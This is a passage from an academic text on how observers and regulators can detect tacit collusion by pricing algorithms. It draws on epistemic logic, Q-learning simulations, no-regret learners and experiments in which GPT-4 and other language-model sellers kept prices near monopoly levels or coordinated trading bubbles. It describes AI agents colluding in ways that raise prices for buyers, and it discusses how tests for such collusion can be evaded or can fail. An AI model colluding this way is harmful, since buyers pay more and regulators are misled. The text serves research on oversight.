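Engineers call a requirement of this form diagnosability. They study it in discrete-event systems, which change in separate steps, as when a valve opens or a pump fails. The observer cannot see a fault directly and has to infer it from other signals. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, traces the idea to work by Sampath and colleagues in 1995, which required the observer to detect every fault within a fixed number of steps. He shows that this is impossible for a delay of N steps exactly when two histories exist such that:

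- a fault occurs at some step k of one history;
- the other history is free of faults up to step k + N;
- the observer sees the same thing in both up to step k + N.

In the market with hidden costs, two grim sellers at low cost and two follow-the-cost sellers at high cost produce such a pair of histories for every N.

*Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) uses three small systems to illustrate when an observer can know that a fault has occurred. In each, the observer sees the same signal at every step as long as there is no fault. If a fault leaves the signal unchanged, the observer never knows about it. If the signal disappears at the moment of the fault, the observer knows immediately. If a fault always changes the signal permanently, but after a delay of any length, the observer will eventually know, though not within any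 fixed time.

Deadlines matter to a regulator because a finding that is only guaranteed to come eventually could come after the buyers have gone. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) describes a compromise for a power supply, in which an alarm that cannot report the exact moment of failure at least reports the failure before the battery runs out.

In our market, o learns nothing by waiting beyond five periods. There are four possible pairs of prices, so at least one pair must occur twice in the first five periods. The sellers' strategies depend only on last period's prices and the fixed cost, so prices repeat in a cycle from then on. Two runs that match for five periods will therefore match forever. If each seller had 15 possible prices, the limit would be 226 periods.

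An observer also needs memory. In the system where the signal disappears for one step, an observer who sees only the current signal no longer knows about the fault as soon as the signal returns. Similarly, o can recognise a punishment only if it remembers the preceding cut.

Perfect recall makes model checking undecidable in Huang and van der Meyden's full logic, but o's problem is easier. Bollig and colleagues prove that model checking with perfect recall is EXPSPACE-complete in their logic if no formula refers to what one agent knows about another agent's knowledge. Their logic has no names for strategies, but if Σ is a finite list of pricing rules like those above, we can write each seller's rule into the state of the system and apply their result.

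A regulator that cannot tell the difference from prices alone can look for more information. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2018) describes the similar engineering problem of finding a smallest set of sensors that makes a system diagnosable. It also considers the stricter requirement that the system remain diagnosable after losing a sensor. A regulator that depends on cost data from one seller, for example, would not meet this requirement, because the seller could stop providing the data.

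### Known costs and changing costs

If the observer o knows that costs are low, o can establish collusion in our market from High prices in the first period alone, because two grim sellers are the only pair that charges High at low cost.

This depends on leaving always High out of Σ. If we add it, the sellers might be charging High when costs are low without being ready to punish anyone. An observer who knows the costs can then tell that the price is supracompetitive, but not what keeps it there. Cost data from the sellers themselves may also be unreliable, because colluding sellers would have a reason to report high costs.

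Even if o does not know the level of costs, it can tell which strategies the sellers are using by seeing that costs have fallen and then looking at the next prices. When costs fall from high to low, follow-the-cost sellers switch to Low and grim sellers stay High.

But suppose o knows only that costs will fall at some point. Competing sellers will eventually cut their prices, which shows o that they are competing. If the sellers are colluding, o can never establish it, because as long as prices stay High, costs may not have fallen yet. If o knows that costs will fall within a year, o can also establish collusion, since only grim sellers would keep prices High after that year. This fits Bollig's proof that a single observer who can detect every fault within N steps can also confirm the absence of faults with the same delay, and vice versa. Without a deadline, as in the first case, an observer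 may be able to do one but not the other.

With more prices, colluding sellers also respond to costs. If a tax cut lowers the cost per unit by 0.6 in the numerical example, the competitive price falls by 0.4 and the price that maximises joint profit falls by 0.3. The observer o would need a good estimate of demand to tell which response it is seeing.

### Forcing a price cut

P₂ is about how seller 2 responds to HH and to LH. As long as both sellers charge High, o sees the response to HH every period but never the response to LH. An observer who can intervene can create LH by forcing seller 1 to charge Low for one period. In our market, a grim seller 2 will then charge Low, while a follow-the-cost seller 2 at high cost will keep charging High, so the two histories that looked alike will now differ.

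To test P₁, o has to force seller 2 to undercut instead. If both sellers use grim, the first test will have left prices at Low, so o must force both sellers back to High for one period before running this test. One period is enough because grim depends only on the last period's prices.

Forced deviations require far fewer observations than learning a whole strategy. With 15 prices, a strategy like those above has 225 entries. But if both sellers charge the tenth-lowest price, each can undercut it in only nine ways, so nine tests per seller cover every possible cut from that price. Researchers can easily run such tests on simulated sellers, but a regulator that forced a real shop to cut its prices would be interfering with its business.

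The test can still fail in several ways:

- Seller 2 might forgive the first cut and punish the second. A single forced cut would then find no punishment, and would also use up the forgiveness.
- Seller 2 might recognise the intervention and ignore it, although it would punish a cut that seller 1 chose.
- Seller 2 might respond for innocent reasons, as a price-matching shop does, or as a short-sighted firm does in a market with many prices.

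A successful test doesn't establish low costs either. Two grim sellers at high cost would respond the same way, so o would know P₁ and P₂ but not Col. It may be reasonable for o to exclude this case, because at high cost Low earns less than High whatever the rival does, so a seller would lose money by carrying out its threat.

### Price wars that start by accident

An outside observer can sometimes see punishments without intervening, because random events trigger them. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, point out that when firms have perfect information, the threats that sustain collusion work so well that no firm ever carries them out. An observer may then be unable to distinguish collusion from competition using price data. They show that firms do carry out punishments when they cannot monitor one another perfectly.

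In their model, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on total output and on random demand. Each firm sees the price and its own output, but not demand or the output of others. The firms restrict output to keep the price high. If the price falls below an agreed trigger, they start a price war, producing as much as they would in the one-shot equilibrium for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again. A firm that secretly overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, these effects balance, so no firm gains by cheating. Price wars still happen, because demand is sometimes low enough to push the price below the trigger.

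The firms know that nobody has cheated, because each can work out that restricting output was in the others' interest. A low price must therefore reflect low demand. They still fight the price war, because if they ignored low prices, every firm would have a reason to overproduce. So knowing a rival's strategy doesn't prevent punishment, even when a firm can infer from it that the rival is innocent.

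In Green and Porter's example with weekly prices, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks. Normal periods last 40 weeks on average, so there is about one price war a year. A few years of data would contain several price wars, which would never occur if demand were steady.

An observer could still misinterpret a fall and recovery in prices. According to Green and Porter, economists had usually taken a sharp one as a sign that established firms were fighting off a new competitor, or that a cartel had broken down and reformed. Demand could also explain the pattern. In the model, each period's demand is independent of the last, so one week of weak demand cannot explain ten weeks of low prices. But if slumps in demand normally last ten weeks, competing firms could produce a similar price record.

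The evidence is also only probabilistic, as it is in statistical tests for collusion. Green and Porter show that an observer with a long enough record can estimate the trigger price and the length of price wars. But if an unlucky series of demand shocks could produce any record under competition, K_o Col remains false. Price wars also do not show that collusion is tacit. Green and Porter accept that firms could arrive at such a scheme without an agreement, but they assume an explicit one because they consider the scheme complex.

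### Assumptions about strategies

Knowing that the sellers have few strategies to choose from also helps o. Suppose that both sellers bought their software from a vendor that offers only grim and always Low. If o knows this, it can conclude from one period of High prices, without intervening, that both sellers use grim, because the vendor offers no other strategy that ever sets a High price.

If the sellers can edit the software, however, o may be wrong. A seller that has switched to always High would produce the same prices, but o's conclusion would still count as knowledge in the model, because the model contains no such seller. Bollig warns of the opposite mistake, in which a model includes histories that could never happen, so o may seem not to know something it could safely conclude.

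Strategies also have to remain stable for long enough. Suppose o forces seller 1 to undercut and seller 2 responds with Low. If seller 2's strategy is fixed, this shows how it would have responded the day before. But if sellers can change strategy at any time, seller 2 might have switched from always High to always Low by coincidence. Any record of prices could come from sellers that keep switching between these two strategies and never respond to each other. Seeing the same response in many tests would make coincidence very unlikely, but would not rule it out.

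Programs that learn pose a more realistic problem. A forced cut gives the other program new data, which may change the strategy that o is trying to test. The program may also respond differently in June even if o correctly establishes how it responded in March. In June, an observer with memory would know that the sellers colluded in March, but not whether they still do.

### Visible transactions

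So far, o has seen the prices customers pay. If o sees only list prices, two sellers that appear to charge High may be competing through secret discounts. A colluding seller could also punish its rival with discounts o cannot see, so a forced cut would seem to have no effect.

Splitting the information between observers can cause a similar problem. Suppose one authority sees only seller 1's prices and another sees only seller 2's. If seller 1 is forced to cut its price, the first authority sees the cut but not seller 2's response. The second sees seller 2's price fall, but cannot tell whether seller 1 provoked this if seller 2 might have had another reason to lower its price. Neither knows P₂, although they could deduce it together. In such a setting, Bollig counts a fault as diagnosed only if at least one observer can infer it from its own observations.

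Making every transaction public would help o, but it would also help the sellers monitor each other. Green and Porter note that their assumption of imperfect information does not fit industries where transactions are few and publicly announced, or where firms have accurate and current data on market shares. With perfect monitoring, firms would no longer fight price wars by accident, and o would lose that evidence. The effect depends on which data are public. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study collusion when firms' prices are private and their quantities are public, the setting they say the economist George Stigler originally had in mind. Giving transaction data to a regulator in confidence adds to o's information without adding to the sellers'.

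### Reading or copying the program

An observer with access to a seller's program can learn its strategy directly. Formally, we replace K_o with D_{o,σ(1),σ(2)}, which adds both strategies to o's information. P₁ and P₂ depend only on these strategies, so o can deduce whether they are true before the sellers set any prices. Similarly, the eavesdropper in Huang and van der Meyden's example could deduce more after learning the encrypter's strategy.

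The strategies may also reveal the sellers' costs. If o knows that a seller uses follow-the-cost and sees it charge High, o can deduce that costs are high. But a grim seller starts High whether costs are high or low. So when both sellers use grim, o cannot deduce Col even from both programs and all the prices, because it still doesn't know the costs.

If the code is too complicated to read, a copy that o can run may be just as useful. o can give the copy a history in which its rival has just undercut it and see how it responds, without disturbing the market. Restarting the copy before every trial keeps one test from affecting the next, even if the seller forgives the first cut. The copy has to include all the data the program has stored, such as past prices or estimates, or it may respond differently from the original.

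A seller that runs on a language model may also have a hidden prompt containing its operator's instructions. The same model could use grim with one prompt and follow-the-cost with another, so with only a copy of the model, o can't tell which of several possible strategies the seller uses. If the program continues to learn, the copy soon becomes out of date.

Randomness causes a different difficulty. Suppose that costs are low and seller 2 answers each undercut by going Low for good with probability r, and otherwise stays High. With δ = 0.6, seller 1 can undercut once, then charge Low if seller 2 punishes it and return to High if not. It earns an average of

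0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × [r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3] = 3.8 − 1.2r.

If r is at least 2/3, this is no more than the 3 it earns by staying High. A seller that punishes only two cuts in three can therefore still deter its rival, but P₂ is false of it because it sometimes stays High after a cut. One trial with a copy would miss the punishment a third of the time, while the chance that ten independent trials would all miss it is about 1 in 59,000. So o should run many trials and use a formula or test that allows for probabilities.

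### What a strategy reveals about reasoning

Even a complete strategy does not show why a program follows it. One program might predict its rival's response to a price cut and calculate that staying High is more profitable. Another might look up its price in a table that a programmer wrote. If they charge the same price in every situation, the logic cannot distinguish them, just as it could not distinguish the price-matching shop from a punisher. The difference matters if collusion requires mutual understanding.

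Game theorists face a similar problem when they try to infer players' reasoning from their moves. A player reasons at one level if it chooses a best response to its beliefs about the other player. It reasons at two levels if it also believes that the other player does this, and gives up that belief only when the other's moves contradict it. Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg (2021), in *The implications of finite-order reasoning*, ask what a researcher can infer about these levels from behaviour without knowing which beliefs the players consider possible.

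One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players repeat three times. The low-cost profits in our market meet its conditions. In the third period, a seller that reasons at one level charges Low, because it has no later periods to influence. A seller that reasons at two levels may foresee this and charge Low in the second period too. But if its rival's first-period price was one it believed a rational rival would never set, it can conclude that the rival is not rational and charge High in the second period, hoping that the rival will reward it. A High price in the second period therefore does not rule out two levels of reasoning.

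An observer who knows a seller's whole strategy can learn more than one who sees a single play of the game. At least one of the rival's two possible first prices must be compatible with rationality, and after that price a seller that reasons at two levels has to charge Low. If the seller's strategy is to charge High in the second period after either first price, the observer can conclude that the seller does not reason at two levels. A single play could not show this, because the rival sets only one price in the first period.

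Sometimes an observer can't infer anything about a player's level of reasoning, even from the player's whole strategy. Brandenburger and colleagues also consider the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop the game or let it continue. If the player who moves first also has the last move, every strategy of the other player, including never stopping, is compatible with every level of reasoning.

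At best, behaviour sets an upper limit on the number of levels at which a player reasons. In an extended abstract in the *Proceedings of the 15th Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge* (2015), the same three researchers explain that anyone who reasons at three levels also reasons at two. A strategy compatible with three levels could therefore come from a player who reasons at fewer levels, or not at all. A pricing program that behaves as if it had a detailed model of its rival may just be following a habit.

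Judging by the abstract, researchers can sometimes learn more by changing the payoffs. In one experimental design, players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on only one neighbour's choice. Changing certain other players' payoffs should affect someone who reasons at two levels but not someone who reasons at one. An outside observer with a copy of a pricing program could try something similar by changing the information it receives about its rival's costs while keeping its own costs and the price history the same. A program that predicts its rival's behaviour might then change its price. This can work only if the rival's costs are among the program's inputs, and even then the program might be looking up the new price in a table that includes those costs rather than predicting its rival's behaviour.

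## Simulated markets of learning algorithms

Researchers who simulate a market know its costs and demand, can read each program's pricing rule, and can force price cuts. Simulations are therefore well suited to testing whether high prices depend on knowledge of a partner's strategy. Many of these experiments use Q-learning, which does not represent the partner's strategy.

### How a Q-learner sets prices

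A Q-learner keeps a table with one entry for each combination of a state and a price. The state is usually the pair of prices from last period. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next state).

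The learning rate α determines how much weight new experience gets. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate in the current state, but sometimes tries a random price to test what it earns. The rival enters the formula only through the profit and the next state, so the program treats the rival as part of the environment.

### High prices and a forced cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learners in a market where each sells a slightly different product that costs 1 per unit to produce. The one-shot equilibrium price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The programs choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Their memory holds only last period's prices, so each program's Q-table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. In the paper's main experiment, the share of prices a program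 picks at random falls from about two thirds after 100,000 periods to 2% after a million. A session ends once neither program's pricing rule has changed for 100,000 periods.

The paper measures profit on a scale where the one-shot equilibrium is 0% and monopoly is 100%. The two programs averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions, and between 70% and 90% across different learning rates and amounts of exploration. Three sellers reached 64% and four reached 56%. Profits came close to the competitive level when punishment was impossible or could not matter. They fell to 16% when δ was 0.35, and when the programs had no memory, profits were only slightly above what the coarse price grid would produce.

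Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut for a single period. Its rival cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. Undercutting reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both prices fell below the forced price before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that this pattern is hard to explain as a stable system returning to rest but makes sense as punishment.

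The programs never learned grim strategies. According to the paper, this is because a random experiment would eventually trigger a grim punishment, leaving both programs stuck at low prices until further experiments got them out.

### Punishment or a return to rest

In 92% of Calvano and colleagues' sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from all 225 states, which the researchers took as evidence that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found almost the same thing in 89% of their 1,024 pairs but drew the opposite conclusion. If every state leads back to the same prices, prices will recover after any disturbance, so the recovery does not show that the programs were responding to a price cut.

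They therefore forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its own price from 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as before. The economists Epivent and Lambin had already found such price wars after price rises. The cuts could still be punishment, since a strategy can punish any departure from the usual prices, but it is odd for a seller to punish a rival for raising its price.

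The programs' behavior against an opponent that would punish them is more telling. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each trained program with a grim opponent, starting from a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it and set off a permanent price war. The programs' tables had room for punishing strategies, since the two researchers wrote some by hand into tables of the same size, but training had not produced them.

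The two papers seem to disagree about whether the programs were optimising. Calvano and colleagues report that in about half of the sessions in their main experiment, each program's behaviour along the usual path was a best response to the other's, and they conclude that even a smart opponent could hardly exploit the programs. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations, only one pair of programs played best responses to each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the results differ because the two papers considered different kinds of deviation. On their reading, Calvano and colleagues tested whether a program would gain by changing one price and then returning to its own rule. A rule that passes this test is optimal only if it passes in every state, including states that never occur in normal play, and Calvano and colleagues say that their programs rarely do. A better plan can start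 with an unprofitable price cut and recover the loss by setting different prices in the states that follow.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained their algorithms differently, stopping after a fixed two million periods. When they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the gain from the best possible reply fell from 17.5% to 10.4%. That is still far from zero, although five pairs is a small sample.

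They also report work by den Boer and colleagues showing that the pattern of cut, response and recovery can come from strategies that are neither an equilibrium nor a system of rewards and punishments. For example, suppose that in the two-price market seller 1 always charges High, seller 2 copies seller 1's previous price, and δ is 0.95. If we force seller 1 to undercut once, seller 2 charges Low in the next period and then returns to High. Seller 1 earns 5 and then 0, which is worth less than the 3 + 2.85 it would have earned by staying High. This looks like successful deterrence, but the strategies are not an equilibrium because seller 2 could earn 5 in every period by always charging Low. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that a proper test has to check every possible deviation by either seller.

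The rival lowered its price after a forced undercut in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. A version of P₂ that required only some price cut in response would therefore be true in nearly all of the pairs, even though only one pair meets the best-response condition.

The programs had not learned a way of colluding that worked with new partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, profits fell from 85% to about 20% before further learning raised them again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with learning switched off, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. A program's estimates contain some information about its partner, because they come from profits that depended on the partner's responses. But this information is reliable only for situations the two programs have often been in together.

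### High prices from poor estimates

High prices alone are not evidence of threats, because programs that cannot punish can also reach them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes several such cases. Abada and Lambin studied programs that keep too little information about the past to punish anyone. These programs priced competitively when they could explore fully, but could end up with high prices when their exploration was limited. Hansen and colleagues found that two identical programs without randomness can also reach high prices, because they always experiment at the same time. Neither ever undercuts alone, so neither learns that undercutting is profitable.

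Even programs that experiment independently can fall into a similar trap. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call it spontaneous coupling and analyse it mathematically by approximating the learning process in continuous time. Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two Q-learners without memory, each of which has just one estimate for each action. With the profits of the two-price market, and programs that care only about the current period, it works roughly like this:

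1. Both programs charge High, and their estimates for High are close to 3.
2. Occasional experiments with Low earn 5, which raises the estimate for Low until one program prefers it.
3. The other program now earns 0 from High, so it soon switches to Low as well.
4. Both earn 1, and their estimates for Low fall. Their estimates for High change slowly, because they now rarely charge High.
5. High looks better again, and both return to it.

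Each program's estimate for High comes mostly from periods when the other was also charging High, and its estimate for Low comes increasingly from periods when the other was charging Low. It therefore compares 3 with 1, when it should compare what each price would earn against the same rival price. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises the result as alternating phases of cooperation and defection, which appear when the rate of experimentation is moderate. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the trap disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. Such programs learn to charge Low here.

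At any moment, a program without memory has a preferred price that does not depend on last period's prices. If we froze it, it would be an always-High or always-Low seller, and P₂ would be false. A seller that knew its partner was frozen at High would undercut it. Like the Q-learners with memory, these programs keep prices high partly because they lack information that would lead them to compete.

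### The learning rule as a strategy

Freezing a program makes the logic easier to apply, but it removes the learning that produced the high prices. To keep the learning, we have to treat the learning rule as the strategy and the current estimates as part of the state. For a Q-learner, the rule includes α, δ and the schedule for random experiments. That schedule depends on the period number, so the state must include the period number and the program must observe it.

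In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, both programs use the same learning rule. If Σ contains only that rule, the programs satisfy the literal knowledge test in every session, whatever prices they end up charging.

In this market, a seller with full memory could work out a Q-learning rival's current strategy if it knew the rival's learning rule and starting table and the market's demand and cost figures. The rival's estimates depend only on its starting table, past prices and its own past profits, which can be calculated from the prices and the demand and cost figures. The seller could therefore recompute the rival's whole table from the public price history and predict how the rival would respond to an undercut today, except when it experiments. An outside observer with the code and complete records could do the same. The Q-learners themselves don't do this, because they remember only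 one period of prices and have no procedure for modelling a rival.

Random experiments cause a more serious problem, because the logic can't express probabilities. A Q-learner that still experiments might charge any of the 15 prices in any state, so P₂ is false of it even if it responds to an undercut with a lower price 999 times in 1,000. In Calvano and colleagues' set-up, the probability of an experiment never reaches zero, so P₂ would stay false unless someone switched the experiments off.

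### High prices without threats

Once learning rules count as strategies, we can ask whether one rule is a best response to another. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study this in a market with two sellers, where the one with the lower price gets all the customers and the two share them if their prices are equal. The sellers have no costs and can charge at most 1. When there are many possible prices, the competitive price is close to zero.

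One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by always charging the best single price, given the prices its rival set. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret per period becomes negligible, however the rival behaves. The other seller, the optimiser, draws its price from the same probability distribution in every period, whatever the learner charges.

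Suppose first that the optimiser picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the learner charges p, it sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. The learner therefore learns to charge about 1/2, far above the competitive price, and the optimiser makes money whenever it draws a lower price.

The optimiser can do better by choosing the distribution carefully. Suppose its price is above p with probability 1/(ep), for every p from 1/e (about 0.37) to just under 1, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The learner then earns p × 1/(ep) = 1/e at any price in this range, so it has no reason to prefer a low one. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes almost 1 the learner's most profitable price. The optimiser then undercuts the learner 63% of the time and also earns about 1/e on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found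 these profits numerically for markets with up to 200 prices.

| The learner's rival | Learner earns | Rival earns | Average price buyers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws prices uniformly at random | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Uses the best fixed distribution | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, as the learner does | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

A no-swap-regret algorithm has a stronger guarantee, that it could not have earned noticeably more even by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. If the learner has this guarantee, neither seller in the second row can gain much by changing its program. The learner's rival never reacts, so the learner can do no better than find the best price against a fixed distribution, which it does. An earlier theorem shows that no algorithm the optimiser could switch to, including one that makes threats,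 would earn noticeably more against such a learner than the best fixed distribution.

A search for punishing strategies finds none here. If we force the learner to cut its price, the optimiser keeps drawing from the same distribution. If we force the optimiser to cut its price once, a typical no-regret learner barely reacts, because one period hardly changes the long history it learns from. The learner would lower its price if the optimiser's cut were permanent, but it would also do so after a lasting fall in demand.

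Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts the mathematics but denies that this is collusion. He argues that collusion requires at least two complicit sellers, and that the learner does what any good pricing algorithm would do when demand is stable. Only the optimiser behaves non-competitively. When the learner charges almost 1, the optimiser could undercut it every time and earn almost 1 for a while, instead of the 0.37 it accepts to keep the learner's price high.

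Hartline's classification fits the definition of tacit collusion used here, because the optimiser's prices do not depend on the learner's conduct. P₁ and P₂ are false, while the condition that the two strategies be best responses holds approximately. But buyers pay 74% of the monopoly price however we classify the outcome, and Hartline concludes that ensuring competitive prices would require regulating sellers like the optimiser. He adds that a regulator may struggle to tell such a seller from one that prices badly.

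The optimiser can reach high prices without knowing the learner's strategy. Any pricing method that earns it at least as much as random pricing leads to high prices, so it could find one by trial and error. If each seller were told the other's algorithm, neither would have a good reason to change its own. The same is true of two patient grim sellers, but not of most Q-learning pairs. We therefore cannot identify collusion by asking whether high prices would survive if the sellers learned one another's strategies.

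### Traders who see only the market price

In financial markets, a trading program may have to infer its rivals' actions from a noisy price. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates Q-learning speculators with private information about an asset's value. A speculator that trades aggressively on its information moves the price and reveals some of that information. Without communicating, the speculators learn to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, and all earn more as a result.

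They get there in one of two ways, depending on how much random trading there is:

- When there is little noise, and enough of the other investors trade without regard to information, the speculators learn price-trigger strategies. They hold back until the price moves in a way that suggests a rival has traded too much, and then trade aggressively themselves. This resembles the price wars in Green and Porter's model.
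- When there is a lot of noise, the speculators acquire what Dou and colleagues call an over-pruning bias. A program that trades aggressively and loses money through bad luck lowers its estimate of aggressive trading. It then stops trying it, and so never finds out that the loss was bad luck.

Goldstein (2026), in a presentation to a European Central Bank forum, calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both make the market less liquid and prices less informative about what assets are worth, so neither high profits nor poor market quality is enough to identify the mechanism.

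P₂ would need to change to fit the price-trigger strategies. Under P₂, seller 2 responds whenever seller 1 undercuts, but a trader that cannot see its rival's orders will miss a deviation hidden by noise. The formula should instead have the trader become aggressive when the *price* crosses the trigger, whatever the cause. The over-pruning traders make no threat, so they need no such formula. The relevant formula for them would be the best-response formula, which should be false if a trader could profit by trying aggressive trading again.

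Newer simulations add planning. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes speculators trained with modules that anticipate how today's trades will affect later prices. When enough other investors buy because prices are rising, the speculators learn to buy together, create a bubble, and then coordinate their selling. This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion because each speculator has a reason to abandon the plan once a large bubble has formed, and anyone who deviates is difficult to punish if no large bubble forms. The speculators still found workable strategies built from several price triggers. A formula about a single response in the next period could not describe these strategies, since what a trader should do depends on how far the bubble has grown.

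### From simulations to deployed agents

Recent pricing simulations don't all support the view that learning programs fail to punish. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) trained an algorithm that punishes a deviation for exactly one period and then cooperates again, which was enough to make collusion worthwhile in its market. It would not be enough in the two-price market, where undercutting gains 2 today and one period of Low prices costs only 2δ tomorrow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports rewards and punishments that are more stable than those of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners. Its test compares profits over 100 periods after forcing a program to make the most profitable short-term cut, so it doesn't address Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's objection that a more elaborate plan might still be profitable. The case that programs fail to punish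 is therefore strong for the standard Q-learning experiment, but it may not extend to other algorithms.

Simulations run much faster than real markets. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle at the midpoint of the settings tried. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years. Prices begin to rise well before then, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But the program would then meet rivals it had not trained with, the situation in which the Q-learners' high prices collapsed. When Calvano and colleagues let such pairs go on learning, most of the profit came back in less than a tenth of the original training time, which could still be tens of thousands of periods.

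Real markets are also more complicated than these simulations. When a third seller entered and left at random, profits fell below 60% of the way to monopoly and undercutting was often profitable. Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs or demand, which would make it harder for a rival to tell a deviation from a reasonable price cut. The effect of a finer choice of prices is also unclear. Calvano and colleagues still found profits at 70% with 100 possible prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the average fell from 64% with 15 prices to 24% with 100, but they measured prices rather than profits and kept training fixed at two million periods.

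The simulations cannot show which programs firms use, since firms rarely disclose this. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing software and test it in a copy of its market. The Q-learning results are a reason to test it with unfamiliar partners as well as its usual ones. If high prices disappeared with new partners, that would show that the program had no general collusive strategy, but the original pair could still have been colluding.

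## Markets of language-model sellers and their written reasoning

A Q-learner must train for hundreds of thousands of periods before its prices settle. A large language model has already been trained on text, so it needs only written instructions to set prices from the first period. It can also write down its reasons. If these are accurate, an observer could use them to learn what the seller believes about its rivals, which a record of prices cannot show.

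### Two copies of GPT-4

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. In this market, a unit costs 1, the one-shot equilibrium price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. In each of 300 periods, each seller received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It then wrote its reasoning, new notes and a price. The instructions did not describe demand, mention price wars or reveal that the rival was also a program.

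Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. One repeated this point (the "profit prompt"), while the other added that pricing below the competitor will typically increase sales (the "sales prompt"). Over 21 runs each, both led to supracompetitive prices. Prices were higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. With the sales prompt, the average price was 1.69. Sellers with the profit prompt also answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so the difference does not come from information that only one group had.

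The result also holds with a newer model. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report repeating the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

Wording mattered just as much in auctions. Two bidders competed repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. Competition should push bids up to about the full value. Bidders made an average profit of 11.5% of the value when their instructions pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when the instructions pointed out that higher bids win more often. A language model can find profitable wording without a person's help. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, found that a model that repeatedly revises the sellers'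 shared instructions can make tacit collusion more stable.

Sellers can also collude by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model sellers chose quantities of several products rather than prices, and came to specialise in different ones. Specialisation alone is weak evidence of collusion if the sellers' costs differ, because a competing firm also produces more of what it makes cheaply. The test is whether each seller produces less of its rival's product than its own costs would justify.

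### How strongly the sellers respond

High prices in these markets could come from threats, as with grim, or from a habit of pricing high. Fish and colleagues used the last 200 periods to estimate how a GPT-4 seller's price depended on both sellers' prices one period earlier. With the profit prompt, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the seller's next price was about 0.01 lower. Sellers also tended to stay near their own previous price, so if the rival's price stayed 0.10 lower, the seller's would eventually be about 0.02 lower. The response was weaker still with the sales prompt. Fish and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

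An independent optimiser would respond more strongly than this. Suppose a seller cares only about this period's profit and expects its rival to repeat its last price. If s is the seller's share of all potential buyers and r is its rival's, the demand formula implies that it will follow a small price cut by a fraction

sr/(1 − s)

of the cut, which is about 0.4 in this market. It would therefore answer a cut of 0.10 with a cut of 0.04. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The estimates suggest that GPT-4's price depends on its rival's, but they do not reveal punishment, which would have to exceed the short-sighted response.

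A forced deviation would be better evidence. Fish and colleagues could easily have run one, because their simulation can restart from any period with one thing changed. They used this feature to change the sellers' notes rather than a rival's price, and the results are described below.

When a seller with the profit prompt faced one with the sales prompt, both prices stayed supracompetitive, but the profit-prompt seller charged less than it did against a copy of itself. The sales-prompt seller undercut it and earned more. So the price a profit-prompt seller charges depends on its partner, and a seller that sustains high prices with one partner may lose profit to another.

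### Patience, information and the number of sellers

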